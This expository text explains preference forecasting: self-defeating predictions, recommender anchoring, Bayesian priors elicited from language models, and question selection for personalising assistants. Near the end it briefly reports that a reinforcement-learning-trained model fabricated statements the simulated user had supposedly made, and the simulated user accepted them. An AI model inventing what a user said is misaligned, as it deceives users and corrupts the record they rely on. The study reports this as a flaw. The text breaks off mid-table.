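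Hearing a forecast can sometimes change the preference it predicts. If a friend tells Anna that she is bound to love a film, she may watch it more sceptically and end up liking it less. When people form a preference only when asked for it, a forecast they hear beforehand may influence what they form. If Anna reliably came to prefer the thriller whenever she was told that she preferred the comedy, and the reverse, no forecast of that preference could be correct once she heard it. The predictor could still be right if it kept the forecast from her, or it could correctly describe how she would react to each forecast.

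Scriven's proof therefore doesn't show that perfect prediction of preferences is impossible. It concerns predictions of a particular choice when the person choosing can discover the prediction in time to act on it. The wish to defy the prediction, which makes the choice hard to predict, may itself be one of the easiest things to predict about the person.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

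A revealed forecast can still be correct when the response is a matter of degree. In the version with 0 and 1, we can write the response "not-*P*" as 1 − *P*. The forecast is correct when *P* = 1 − *P*, so *P* must be one half. The predictor could not give that answer when limited to 0 and 1, but it can on a continuous scale.

Two papers from 1954 developed this idea. Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which may lead some voters to back the expected winner and others to back the underdog. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered price forecasts. If farmers hear that wheat will be expensive, they may plant more of it, which lowers the price. All three concluded that a forecaster who knows how people will react can, under certain conditions, publish a forecast that comes true even after they react.

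Suppose a system displays a predicted rating *p* between 0 and 5, and a user who has seen it gives the rating *f*(*p*), also between 0 and 5. A correct forecast is a fixed point, a value for which *f*(*p*) = *p*. The difference *f*(*p*) − *p* can't be negative at *p* = 0, because the lowest possible rating is 0, and it can't be positive at *p* = 5, because the highest is 5. If the user's response has no sudden jumps as *p* changes, the difference must equal zero for some *p* from 0 to 5, and that *p* is a correct forecast. Simon used a more general result of this kind, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

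Suppose a contrary user rates a film 5 − 0.5*p* after seeing the prediction *p*. The higher the prediction, the lower the rating. A correct forecast must satisfy

$$p = 5 - 0.5p, \quad\text{so}\quad 1.5p = 5 \quad\text{and}\quad p \approx 3.33.$$

| Prediction shown | Rating given | Rating minus prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | +5 |
| 2 | 4 | +2 |
| 3 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 |
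| 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

The user reacts against every prediction, yet a prediction of 3.33 would still come true. To find that number, the system needs information about how the user reacts. It could get this by trial and error, each time showing the rating the user gave to the last similar film. Starting from 4, it would show 3, then 3.5, 3.25 and 3.375, getting closer to 3.33. This takes several interactions, so for a new user the system would have to rely on how other people react.

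The result depends on the response having no jumps. If a user rates a film 5 whenever the prediction is below 2.5, and 0 otherwise, no prediction is correct. Scriven uses a similar case against Simon. Suppose 54% of voters favour a candidate, but 8% of the electorate will switch to her opponent if a published forecast shows her winning. Any forecast above 50% then gives her 46% of the vote, and any forecast of 50% or less gives her 54%, so every published forecast is wrong. If only 3% would switch, a forecast of 51% would be correct. Jumps at 50% are plausible in elections because the predicted winner changes there.

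Rounding can also create jumps. Suppose the contrary user and the system can both use only whole stars, and the user rounds halves up. A prediction of 3 then gets a rating of 4, a prediction of 4 gets a rating of 3, and every other prediction is wrong too. The system would always be off by at least one star, though an error of one star is still close. Vote counts are also whole numbers, but rounding hardly matters in a large electorate.

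Scriven adds that Simon's forecaster succeeds by knowing things the voters don't, namely how they would have voted without a forecast and how they will react to one. A rich voter could pay for the same research and then vote in a way that makes an exact forecast wrong.

Scriven also claims that a contrary person can falsify statistical forecasts as easily as other forecasts. If someone predicts that Omar will choose a certain kind of cake on *r*% of his visits, he can choose it on (100 − *r*)% instead. But this rule fails when *r* is 50, because his response then matches the forecast. To falsify every forecast, he would need a rule with a jump in it, such as always choosing that kind of cake if the forecast is exactly 50%.

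More than one prediction can be correct. Suppose a suggestible user rates a film 1 after seeing any prediction up to 2, and 4 after seeing any prediction of 3 or more, with the rating rising steadily in between. Predictions of 1, 2.5 and 4 would all come true. Rummens and Cuypers mention a still more suggestible agent, a fatalist who always does what is predicted, which makes every prediction correct. Perfect predictions of this agent would give no information about what the agent wanted beforehand.

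A correct displayed forecast can also fail to show how a contrary person would have rated a film without it. The user who rates films 5 − 0.5*p* will give a film 3.33 after seeing a forecast of 3.33, but might have given the same film a 2 if the system had shown no prediction.

### Displayed predictions and real ratings

Experiments suggest that people tend to move towards predictions they are shown. In 2003, Dan Cosley and colleagues asked users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to re-rate films. For some films, the site displayed a "prediction" that the researchers had set above or below the user's earlier rating. The new ratings shifted towards the displayed number.

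Comparing two ratings of the same film helps separate the effect of the displayed prediction from the user's taste, but these users had already seen and rated the films. In 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues reported three laboratory experiments, two of which tested people who had just watched a television programme. Participants saw what they believed was a recommender system's prediction of their rating, but the researchers had set some of the predictions artificially high or low. People who saw higher predictions gave higher ratings. The effect grew roughly in proportion to how far the researchers had moved the prediction, and it depended on how reliable people thought the system was.

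That last finding suggests that participants partly treated the prediction as evidence about the programme, or about their own taste. The earlier anchoring experiments found that a random number can also change the prices people give, but a number that seems to come from a knowledgeable source may give them a reason to reconsider. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the display changed how much people enjoyed the programme or only the score they gave it. Averages can also hide a minority of users whose ratings moved the other way.

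This influence makes a predictor look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would give a programme 3 stars without seeing a prediction. The system displays a prediction of 4.5, and the viewer then gives 3.6. The system records an error of 0.9, but its prediction was 1.5 stars above the rating the viewer would have given without seeing it.

A simple model shows how the distortion varies. Write *t* for the rating a person would give without a prediction, *p* for the prediction on display, and *w* for how strongly it pulls the person's answer:

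$$\text{rating} = t + w(p - t)$$

The apparent error is then (1 − *w*) times the true error. The viewer in the example has a *w* of 0.4, so the apparent error is 60% of the true one. For a fatalist, *w* is 1 and the apparent error is zero. For a contrary user, *w* is negative and the system looks worse than it is, so with a *w* of −0.5, a true error of 1 star would appear as 1.5 stars.

The system may also use the distorted rating to make later predictions. If it records 3.6 as the viewer's taste, it will overestimate how much they liked the programme and may recommend it too strongly to similar people. Someone could promote a bad film by submitting false high ratings, which would raise the displayed prediction and might then raise honest users' ratings.

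The studies of digital twins avoided this problem because participants answered without seeing their twins' forecasts. A recommender system can do something similar by hiding its predictions for a random selection of items until users have rated them, and measuring its accuracy only on those ratings. The test would still count only items that people chose to rate, but the hidden predictions could not have influenced their ratings.

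## Estimating preferences before the first choice

At the cold start, a system has only its prior to go on, and displayed predictions have not yet distorted the user's ratings. Suppose a travel app has to guess how a new user would like to get from Zurich to Geneva.

The app could assume nothing and treat the user as equally likely to enjoy or dislike a long journey. If it has records of other people's trips, it could assume that the user is an average traveller. If it also knows that she is a retired teacher without a car, it could use the average for similar people. It would then face the reference class problem again, because it would have to decide which similarities matter. An app with no records could ask a language model what such a traveller would probably want. Language models have learned from a lot of writing about how people travel and what they pay for, so the answer may be better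 than assuming nothing.

### From weights to choices

All of these starting points are beliefs about the user's weights for attributes such as time and price. Economists often connect weights to choices with the multinomial logit model, which extends the formula for Anna's two films to any number of options. Write *x*<sub>j</sub> for the attributes of option *j* and *β* for the user's weights. The probability that the user chooses option *j* is

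$$P(j) = \frac{e^{x_j \cdot \beta}}{\sum_k e^{x_k \cdot \beta}},$$

where *x*<sub>j</sub> · *β* is the option's utility, the weighted sum of its attributes.

In an invented example, Lea loses 0.02 units of utility for every minute of travel and 0.04 for every franc she spends, so she would pay up to 30 francs to save an hour. Jonas cares just as much about money but loses twice as much utility per minute, so he would pay up to 60 francs.

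| | Time | Price | Lea's utility | Chance Lea chooses it | Chance Jonas chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 120 min | 40 francs | −4.0 | 42% | 64% |
| Car | 150 min | 30 francs | −4.2 | 35% | 29% |
| Coach | 200 min | 15 francs | −4.6 | 23% | 7% |

A new user's weights are unknown, so the app averages the forecasts over all the weights its prior allows. If the user is equally likely to resemble Lea or Jonas under that prior, the app estimates a 53% probability that they will choose the train.

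This averaging can make an uninformed prior worse than random guessing. Suppose three journeys take one, two and five hours, and the app's prior gives a 50% chance that each extra hour adds one unit of utility and a 50% chance that each subtracts one. A user who likes long journeys would take the five-hour one 94% of the time, while a user who dislikes them would take the one-hour journey 72% of the time and the two-hour journey most of the rest. Averaging the two cases gives 37% for the one-hour journey, 16% for the two-hour journey and 47% for the five-hour journey. The app therefore predicts that a new user will choose the five-hour journey, although hardly anyone would choose it.

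An app with records of other travellers can use a hierarchical model instead. This assumes that each user's weights come from a population distribution, usually a normal one:

$$\beta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$$

The mean *μ* holds the average traveller's weights. The covariance *Σ* describes how much travellers differ and which of their weights vary together. For example, if people who hate long journeys tend to care less about price, evidence that a user is impatient also lowers her predicted response to a discount. Researchers estimate *μ* and *Σ* from everyone's choices together and use the result as the prior for the next user. They can also let the mean depend on personal characteristics such as age or car ownership, so that the retired teacher starts from a different average than a commuting banker.

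*Undertone* (2026) builds a similar prior to predict how much someone will like an image. It estimates a set of weights for each of 219 other people. The average of these weights gives the forecast for a user with no ratings, and each new rating moves the forecast towards that user's taste. However, new ratings change the weights mostly in ways that the earlier raters differed from one another, so it would be very hard for the system to learn a taste that was unusual in some way none of the 219 shared. Bose and colleagues also learn their prior from earlier users' complete preference profiles, and use it to decide what to ask a new user.

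All these population priors need data from comparable people making comparable choices, which a new product doesn't have.

### How the prior gives way to data

Once a user has rated something, the system has to decide how far to trust the rating over the prior. Suppose users like musicals 3.5 stars' worth on average, and their individual likings vary around that figure with a variance of 0.5. Each user's ratings of particular musicals vary around her own liking with a variance of 1. If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule gives a weighted average of the prior mean and the average of her ratings. Write *v* for the prior variance, *s*² for the variance of the rating noise and *n* for the number of ratings. The weight on the prior is

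$$w = \frac{1/v}{1/v + n/s^2} = \frac{2}{2+n}.$$

A user who gives her first musical 5 stars gets a new forecast of (2/3 × 3.5) + (1/3 × 5), or 4.0. If she keeps giving 5 stars, the forecast approaches 5:

| Ratings so far | Weight on the prior | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 67% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.25 |
| 8 | 20% | 4.7 |
| 18 | 10% | 4.85 |

This prior has the same effect on the forecast as adding two imaginary ratings of 3.5 to the user's record. If users differed less, with a variance of 0.05, the prior would count as much as 20 ratings, and a first rating of 5 would raise the forecast only to 3.57. If they differed more, with a variance of 5, the same rating would raise it to 4.75. The variance therefore determines how quickly the forecast adjusts to an unusual user.

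A prior can also make forecasts worse. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, set out the condition under which a prior beats relying on the data alone. If the user's true liking is *d* stars from the prior mean, the prior reduces the expected squared error as long as

$$n\,(d^2 - 2v) \le s^2.$$

In the musicals example, the prior helps at every stage for the about 84% of users whose true liking is within one star of the average. For a user whose true liking is 2.3 stars, which is 1.2 stars from the average, the prior helps until her third rating. From then on, the plain average of her ratings is slightly more accurate.

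In *In-context Learning for Addressing User Cold-start in Sequential Movie Recommenders*, Liang, Nguyen and colleagues at Amazon (2025) used a language model to make up viewing histories for new users. They gave the model a user's demographics and examples of films that other users had watched, and it listed five films the user might have watched. A recommender system treated these as the user's history and ranked 101 candidate films, including one the user had really watched. On public data from MovieLens, that film was in the top 20 for 38% of users when their only history was a randomly chosen film, and for up to 52% when the history was made up by the language model. On data from an Amazon streaming service, the share rose from 73% to at most 78%.

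These are the best results from six versions of the method, so they probably overstate the benefit. Three of the six did worse than the random film on MovieLens, and one lowered the figure on Amazon's data to 61%.

### Turning a language model's answers into weights

Arcanjo and colleagues used a language model to supply the prior and tested it on seven datasets of people's choices, covering journeys in Switzerland and London, new cars in the United States and China, electric cars, beer and credit cards. The London data record real trips, while people in the other six chose between hypothetical options.

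The researchers asked the language model about trade-offs in money, because utility has no natural unit and a traveller's weights would be hard for the model to state directly. In the Swiss dataset, people chose between a train, a car and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground line. One prompt described a woman aged 39 to 54 with an income of 50,000 to 100,000 francs, commuting second class without luggage and paying her own fare. The model had to state how many francs she would pay to save an hour, and how much extra she would pay to take the train or the car instead of Swissmetro if their travel times and prices were otherwise equal.

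Suppose the model answers that she would pay *V* francs to save an hour. The weights are then

$$\beta_{\text{cost}} = -c, \qquad \beta_{\text{time}} = -c\,\frac{V}{60},$$

where *c* sets the scale. If *V* is 30, a minute counts half as much as a franc, as it does for Lea. The researchers then rescaled the weights so that one standard deviation in price always changed utility by 1. If prices had a standard deviation of 50 francs and journey times one of 60 minutes, a standard deviation in time would change utility by 0.6. For the credit cards, whose features the public data disguise, the model rated each feature's desirability from −100 to 100 instead.

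The resulting weights became the mean of the prior. The researchers did not take the variance from the model. They chose one value using a separate sample of Swiss travellers and kept it for every dataset. They then forecast choices by 100 test users in each dataset, before observing any of those users' choices. This table gives the percentage of correct forecasts:

| | Uninformed prior | Language model, task only | Language model, with personal facts | Population data | Population data, with personal facts |
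|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss journeys | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Cars (US) | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Cars (China) | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| Electric cars | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.1 | 74.5 |

With personal facts, the language model's prior was between 5 and 40 percentage points more accurate than the uninformed one. The largest gains are inflated because the uninformed prior did worse than chance on both journey datasets, for the reason the five-hour journey illustrates. On the London trips, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time, the language model's prior was about 37 points better than chance.

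Predicting choices directly with the language model was less accurate on six of the seven datasets, by up to 18 points. An earlier method, AutoElicit, asks a language model for the weights themselves, using 100 differently worded prompts. It did better than the trade-offs on the Swiss journeys but worse on the London trips, electric cars and beer.

A hierarchical model fitted to other people's choices gave the most accurate forecasts on every dataset. To find out why, the researchers swapped parts between its prior and the language model's. Giving the language model's prior the population's covariance changed its first forecasts by at most two points, so the difference lay in the average weights. The covariance mattered once users had made some choices. On the beer dataset, after five observed choices, using the population's covariance raised the accuracy of the language model's prior from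 73.6% to 78.4%.

### What personal characteristics add

Personal facts substantially improved the population forecasts on only two datasets. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to 78.3% on the London trips and from 46.1% to 54.0% on beer. On the other five datasets, accuracy changed by less than two points, including a slight fall for cars in China. Demographics also did little to improve forecasts of survey answers.

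The London facts included whether someone had a driving licence, a car in the household or a pass for free public transport. These limit which trips are possible or change what they cost. The beer facts included whether people bought beer at all, how often they bought it and what they usually paid. These facts are close to the preferences being predicted, and because they summarise earlier purchases, someone who has supplied them is not strictly a new user. The credit card data had only age, gender and income, which added 0.4 points.

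Relevance is only part of the explanation. The American car buyers had reported their daily mileage, whether they could charge a car at home and how they felt about the environment, but these facts added only 0.1 points. One reason may be that the hierarchical model starts from the assumption that each characteristic has a small effect, which guards against reading too much into a few hundred people's answers. A much larger survey might reveal effects that this one missed.

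Personal facts improved the language model's prior on the two journey datasets and beer but made it less accurate on the other four. The loss was statistically significant only for credit cards, where it was 3.2 points. The population model could learn from the data that age and income barely mattered, whereas the language model had to guess. It may have relied on stereotypes, as the digital twins built from demographics seemed to do.

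### How confident the language model was

Arcanjo and colleagues also had the language model state a plausible range for each trade-off, which could have set the variance of the prior. They judged the result by log-loss, which depends on the probability *p* that a forecast gave to the option the user chose:

$$\text{log-loss} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \ln p_t$$

Here *m* is the number of choices, and a lower log-loss is better. A forecast that gave the chosen option a 90% probability scores 0.11, compared with 0.69 for 50% and 4.61 for 1%. Accuracy measures only whether the option rated most likely was chosen, while log-loss also penalises misplaced confidence.

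On the Swiss journeys, log-loss fell only from 0.883 to 0.842 after six observed choices when the prior used the model's own ranges. With the variance the researchers had chosen, it fell from 0.853 to 0.624. The model's ranges did not significantly harm the first forecasts, but they harmed later ones because the forecasts hardly responded to users' choices. The researchers had to widen the ranges by a factor of about 16 before the prior learned as fast as their own, and by then its first forecasts were significantly worse.

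A range 16 times too narrow implies a variance 256 times too small. In the musicals example, the prior would count as much as 512 ratings instead of two, and a first rating of 5 stars would move the forecast from 3.5 to about 3.503.

One possible reason is that the model's stated uncertainty was about a typical traveller with these characteristics, while the prior also has to cover differences between such travellers. Overconfidence is probably also part of the explanation. Zou and Liu cite a test of eleven language models whose 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time.

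Asking repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked eight times for each user and used the spread of the answers as the variance, log-loss after six choices was 0.765, still far worse than 0.624. Zou and Liu found out why in a study of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which supplied priors for problems such as predicting house prices. The errors in different answers had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, even when the answers came from different companies' models or from reworded prompts. If *K* answers have errors with the same variance and a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average error is the original variance multiplied by

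$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}.$$

With 20 answers whose errors have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of the average error is 0.9525 times that of a single answer's error, so averaging reduces the typical error by about 2%. If the errors were independent, averaging would reduce it by 78%. A system that treats the 20 answers as independent therefore places much more confidence in an estimate that is only slightly more accurate.

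Much of the shared error arose because the prior required each feature's effect with the other features held fixed, and the models described its effect without holding them fixed. For example, a model might attribute to the train itself the extra amount people will pay for its speed. The Swiss prompt specifies equal times and prices to prevent this.

Zou and Liu also raise the possibility that a language model remembers published results instead of reasoning about the problem. That could have inflated the scores Arcanjo and colleagues reported, because their datasets are all public. But memory can't account for all the benefit of such priors. When Zou and Liu used New York housing data from after the model's training, the prior still reduced the typical error by 5.8% compared with the best standard alternative. Across 18 further problems, language models' priors helped on six and hurt on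 four.

A safer approach is to keep the model's best guess but use data to determine how much to trust it. In Zou and Liu's tests, a wrong guess did about a quarter as much harm with this method as with a standard fixed-width prior. But the method needs some data, so it can't protect the first forecast for a service's first user.

### How many people a language model is worth

To measure the value of the language model's prior, Arcanjo and colleagues fitted hierarchical models to random surveys of increasing size and recorded how many users a survey needed before its prior beat the language model's. By log-loss, the number ranged from about 6 users for cars in China to 38 for beer. By accuracy, it was at most about 6 on every dataset except beer, where it was 65 (95% interval 19 to 432).

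The measure can be misleading, as it was for cars in China. The language model's prior had a worse log-loss there than the uninformed prior, yet it was still rated as equivalent to a prior fitted to about six people, because priors fitted to fewer people were badly overconfident and had even worse log-losses.

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, define a similar measure, the equivalent sample size. Write *e*<sub>LLM</sub> for the language model's average error and *e*<sub>N</sub> for the expected error of a standard statistical method trained on *N* people. The equivalent sample size is

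$$N^* = \min\{N : e_N \le e_{\text{LLM}}\},$$

the smallest number of people whose data would let the standard method do at least as well.

Researchers tested GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, on a large American household survey. Each prompt described a person, for example a married 37-year-old engineer in Tennessee with one child, and asked about one fact that the description left out. With 95% confidence, the model predicted home ownership at least as well as data on 590 people would have, drinking at least as well as data on 41, and hourly wage at least as well as data on 17. A second statistical method gave slightly higher figures. For smoking, the researchers could not rule out that data on a single person would have done as well.

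GPT-4 was wrong about smoking 23% of the time and about drinking 40% of the time, yet its forecasts about smoking were less useful. This is probably because most people don't smoke, so someone who has met a few Americans can predict "doesn't smoke" for everyone and usually be right.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, measure how much a language model reveals about a population's average. In one illustration, 40% of real people answer yes to a question, but 60% of the model's simulated people do. A handful of simulated answers gives a wide confidence interval that includes the true 40%, while hundreds would give a narrow interval around 60% that excludes it. The method uses questions with known answers to find how many simulated responses researchers can use before the intervals miss the truth too often, then converts this into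 a number of real people.

On questions about social and political opinions, GPT-4o did best of the eight models tested, with predictions worth a survey of about 58 people. A survey of that size can estimate a percentage near 50 to within about 13 points. When the models predicted how schoolchildren would answer mathematics questions, none did better than a survey of about 20 people.

| | What the language model had to predict | Number of people it was worth |
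|---|---|---|
| Arcanjo and colleagues | A new user's choices, measured by log-loss | About 6 to 38 |
| Gao and colleagues | A fact about an individual | From possibly 1 to at least 590 |
| Huang and colleagues | A population's average answer | About 58 at best for opinions, around 20 or fewer for mathematics |

These figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks and baselines differ. Only the first row concerns predicting individuals' choices, and its values are small. Surveying 25 people is usually cheap, and the average weights from a survey of that size matched or beat the language model's on log-loss in all seven datasets. A language model's prior is therefore most useful for a service's first few users, before anyone has had time to run a survey.

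The table also doesn't show how many of the new user's own choices the prior is worth, whereas the musicals prior was known to be worth two ratings. For the London trips, electric cars and beer, the uninformed prior became as accurate as the language model's prior after one observed choice.

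## Learning from the first few answers

A new user's first answer can improve forecasts of preferences that nobody has asked about. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of an assistant's users want detailed answers and 60% want brief ones. When the assistant offers an example, 70% of the first group ask for it, and so do 20% of the second. A new user asks for the example. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this user wants detail is

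$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.28}{0.40} = 0.70.$$

Suppose also that 80% of people who want detail want technical depth, compared with 30% of those who want brevity. Before the user answered, the forecast for technical depth was 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 50%. It is now 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 65%, although the assistant has not asked about technical depth. If the user had turned down the example, the probability of wanting detail would have fallen to 20%, and the forecast for technical depth to 40%.

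This calculation assumes that, within each group, people who ask for an example are no more likely than others to want technical depth. Such assumptions can cause large errors when questions overlap. Suppose the assistant next offers "a worked case" and the user accepts that too. If the assistant treats this as new evidence of the same strength, it will estimate an 89% probability that the user wants detail. But a worked case is an example, and nearly everyone who accepted the first offer would accept the second, so the probability should stay at about 70%.

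### Choosing the next question

A system that can ask only a few questions should pick ones whose answers tell it a lot. The usual measure is information gain, which is the amount by which an answer can be expected to reduce the system's uncertainty. Write *Z* for the group a user belongs to. The uncertainty about *Z*, known as entropy, is

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z).$$

Entropy is 1 bit for an even chance between two groups and 0 when the group is certain. In the example it starts at 0.97 bits. It falls to 0.88 if the user asks for the example and to 0.72 if the user declines. The information gain weights these two outcomes by their probabilities:

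$$0.97 - (0.4 \times 0.88 + 0.6 \times 0.72) \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}.$$

A simpler rule is to ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict. This can waste questions, as a third possible question shows. Suppose half of each group prefers metric units:

| Question | Share who say yes | Uncertainty about the answer | Information gain about the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you like an example? | 40% | 0.97 bits | 0.19 bits |
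| Do you want technical depth? | 50% | 1 bit | 0.18 bits |
| Do you prefer metric units? | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The answer about units is as unpredictable as possible, but it doesn't help predict the user's other preferences. The assistant should still ask about units if the user wants a recipe, because the answer directly affects how to write the measurements.

After each answer, the system updates its probabilities and recalculates the information gain of the remaining questions, so two users who give different answers may get different questions next. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a system that selected its questions in a similar way needed significantly fewer questions to adapt to new simulated users.

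### When questions make the answer worse

A language model can also ask whatever questions seem sensible. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works using 100 people invented by language models. Each had preferences about how an assistant should explain things, such as how much jargon to use or empathy to show. These preferences depended on the task, since someone might want technical terms when studying for a medical exam but plain language in an emergency. A language model then played each person, answering questions truthfully but volunteering nothing.

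The researchers tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on problems from ten existing benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social reasoning. Each model could ask up to five questions before answering. The researchers then scored how well the answers fitted the person's preferences. A score of 0 meant the answer fitted as well as the one the model gave with no information about the person, and 100 meant it fitted as well as the one the model gave with the full list of preferences.

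The score was below zero for 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark (29%), so asking questions had made the answers worse than generic ones. Each score is an average over many conversations, so the share of individual conversations that went wrong could be higher or lower. Scores ranged from −50 to 40, so no model got halfway to what it could do with full information.

The models asked only about one and a half questions on average. Those that asked more tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.445. But when the researchers made models ask a fixed number of questions, asking more improved results on social reasoning and worsened them on mathematics and science. The researchers suggest that models overcorrect, changing parts of an answer that were already acceptable. For example, a model that learns that a user is anxious might add reassurance and cut a derivation the user needed.

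Personalising also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of the problems when they knew nothing about the person and 60.1% when they asked questions first. When they received all the preferences without asking, they solved 61.8%, so about two thirds of the loss came from adapting the answer rather than from the conversation. The newest models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and current ones may ask better questions.

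### Five questions, chosen with a model of other users

Bose and colleagues used four of the same benchmarks to test CAPE, a system that learns how preferences correlate before it interacts with a new user. Each problem had 50 simulated users and 15 criteria the system could ask about, such as humour, formal definitions or a structured format. The users cared about only two to four criteria on average, and the system could ask five questions.

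If a user cares about three of the 15 criteria, five questions chosen at random will cover one of them on average, and for about one user in four they will cover none. To do better, a system must infer the user's preferences on the criteria it doesn't ask about.

CAPE does this in two stages. It first learns from other users' complete preference profiles how an answer on one criterion changes the forecast for the rest. Then, for each new user, it asks a question, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks the next question. It picks by information gain or by the simpler uncertainty rule, whichever had worked better on that benchmark in earlier trials. After five questions, it predicts the whole profile and passes it to GPT-4.1, which writes the response.

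One problem was to explain why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE first asked two users whether they wanted a conversational tone. One strongly wanted it, so CAPE asked next about humour and then about real-world examples. The other strongly did not want it, so CAPE asked about formal definitions and then structure. It found all three of each user's preferences in five questions.

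The main comparison was with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The researchers trained a language model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to ask questions, and rewarded it according to how well the final answer fitted the user. CAPE has about 12,000 parameters. The scores use the same kind of scale as before, from 0 for a generic answer to 100 for an answer based on the user's full profile:

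| | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask good questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

Reinforcement learning did badly because it had to learn from very little feedback. With 15 criteria, there are 360,360 possible sequences of five questions. The program got only one reward at the end of each conversation, and that reward didn't show which of the five questions had helped. CAPE's training data recorded every preference of every earlier user, and 15 criteria form only 105 pairs, so CAPE could learn the connections between criteria directly.

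The trained language model asked nearly everyone the same things. In mathematics, it never changed its next question based on an answer. In a medical problem, eight users with entirely different preferences got the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything they cared about. When two users answered differently, CAPE changed its next question in 39% to 62% of cases. On two of the benchmarks, reinforcement learning did worse with 15 questions than CAPE did with one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that larger models were not reliably better at judging which answer a particular person would prefer.

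CAPE's result looks less impressive when compared with simply using average preferences. GPT-4.1 scored 75.5 on average when it was given the typical user's preferences and asked no questions, well above reinforcement learning. CAPE's five questions added about five points. When the researchers removed the learned connections between preferences, asking more questions barely improved on using average preferences. Choosing questions well mattered less than these connections, since five well-chosen questions did about as well as six random ones.

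Language models invented the users' preferences and simulated the users in these conversations. The simulated users never misunderstood a question, contradicted themselves or changed their minds. Real users do all of these things, and their answers can depend on how someone asks. The invented preferences may also fit together more neatly than real ones. The digital twins built from demographics relied too much on stereotypes. If the simulated users did too, CAPE may have learned a language model's stereotypes about which preferences go together, and its advantage could be smaller with real people.

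Simulated users can also accept false statements that people would notice. When Bose and colleagues tried a more talkative version, the program trained by reinforcement learning began making up things the user had said earlier, and the simulated user accepted them.

### Describing a person with a few numbers

CAPE needs a list of criteria to ask about. Other systems infer the criteria from people's choices between pairs of answers. They build on reward models, which are programs that give higher scores to the language model answers people prefer. Most reward models give an answer the same score for every reader, even when readers want different things.

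Poddar and colleagues proposed one of the first methods for telling users apart using only a few of their choices. Their program turns these choices into a probability distribution over a hidden variable that represents the kind of user, and the reward model's scores depend on that variable.

Many later systems use a simpler form, which resembles the travellers' weights for time and price. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the score that user *u* would give to answer *y* to question *x* as

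$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x, y).$$

Each *φ*<sub>k</sub> measures a feature of the answer and is the same for everyone, while the weight *w*<sub>u,k</sub> measures how much this user cares about that feature. The program learns the features from many people's choices, so nobody has to be able to explain their own taste. Researchers call such models low-dimensional because a handful of weights describes each person.

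Suppose the program has learned two features that roughly correspond to detail and warmth. Answer A scores 3 for detail and 1 for warmth, and answer B scores 1 and 2. The logit formula turns the difference between the two totals into a probability:

| | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Score for A | Score for B | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 82% |
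| Tom | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Average of the two | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 55% |

A model with the average weights predicts about as well as a coin toss, although Priya and Tom both have clear preferences. For a new user, the program keeps the features fixed and estimates only two weights, which takes far fewer answers than learning their preferences from scratch.

Barreto and colleagues tested this on simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 features of an answer, such as its length or the number of adverbs. Given a new person's choices between ten pairs of answers, their program correctly predicted about 70% of that person's other choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two older language models, did no better than chance when given the same ten choices. These results may not apply well to ordinary users, since hardly anyone rates an answer by its number of adverbs.

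The gains are much smaller with real people. PRISM is a collection of conversations in which people from many backgrounds said which of several responses they preferred. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, and Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, both used it to compare personalised models with a single model for everyone. The table shows how often each predicted the choices of people who were not in the training data but had supplied a few choices of their own:

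| Study | People | One model for everyone | Best personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Simulated, with very diverse tastes | 90.5% | 95.1% |
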